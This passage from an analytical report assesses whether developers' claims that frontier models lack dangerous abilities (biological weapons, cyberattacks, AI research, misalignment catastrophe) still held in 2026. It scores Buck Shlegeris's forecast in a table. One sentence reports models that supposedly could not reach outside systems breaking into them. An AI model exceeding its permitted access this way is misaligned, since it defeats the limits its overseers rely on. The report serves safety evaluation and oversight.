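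This approach has drawbacks. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and a developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic did not repeat the two-day planning trial for Opus 4.6 and reported the Opus 4 result instead. A precautionary classification is also a poor record of when a model gained an ability, because it marks when the developer was no longer confident that the ability was absent.

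In February, Anthropic was less cautious about AI research than about biology. When five of the 16 staff initially gave a worrying answer, the company asked them what they had meant. This may be partly because a developer can filter biology questions without affecting most of its business, whereas Anthropic could hardly block AI research without giving up one of its own main uses for the model. Its November decision to declare the threshold met based on expected progress was closer to its approach to biology.

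### Shlegeris's forecast

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, forecast that inability arguments would fail within a year. How well that describes 2026 depends on the domain:

| Claim about the best models | Position in late 2026 | Had the argument failed? |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having this ability | Yes, and confidence had already gone by 2025 |
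| They cannot add seriously to the danger of cyberattacks | GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold in April | Yes |
| They cannot replace scarce experts on novel weapons | Anthropic still makes the claim, less confidently | No, but it is weak |
| They cannot double the pace of AI progress | Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November | Yes, on the basis of expected progress |
| They cannot replace all of Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close | No |
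| They cannot cause a catastrophe through misalignment | METR's reviewers relied mainly on limited abilities in October | No |

The forecast was right for domains where a model can do harm by helping with a fairly well-defined task, but premature for domains that require sustained independent work or rare judgement. It also applied only to the strongest models. Developers can still make convincing inability arguments for small or old models, and Anthropic was still relying on Sonnet 4's weaker abilities in February 2026.

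An inability argument can fail in two ways. The claim may turn out to be false, as it did when models that supposedly could not reach outside systems broke into them. Or the claim may still be true but no longer have enough evidence to support it. The argument about AI research was already failing in this second way in February, when Anthropic's tests were nearly saturated and it had to rely on a survey instead. METR still believed the claim in May, but for reasons that Anthropic had not given.

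Some of the claims that survived are also hard to test. METR did not have enough long tasks to find the limits of Mythos 5, and very few people are qualified to judge whether a model could replace a leading weapons specialist. The survival of these claims is therefore some evidence that the models still lack these abilities, but it also reflects the lack of a test that could show otherwise.
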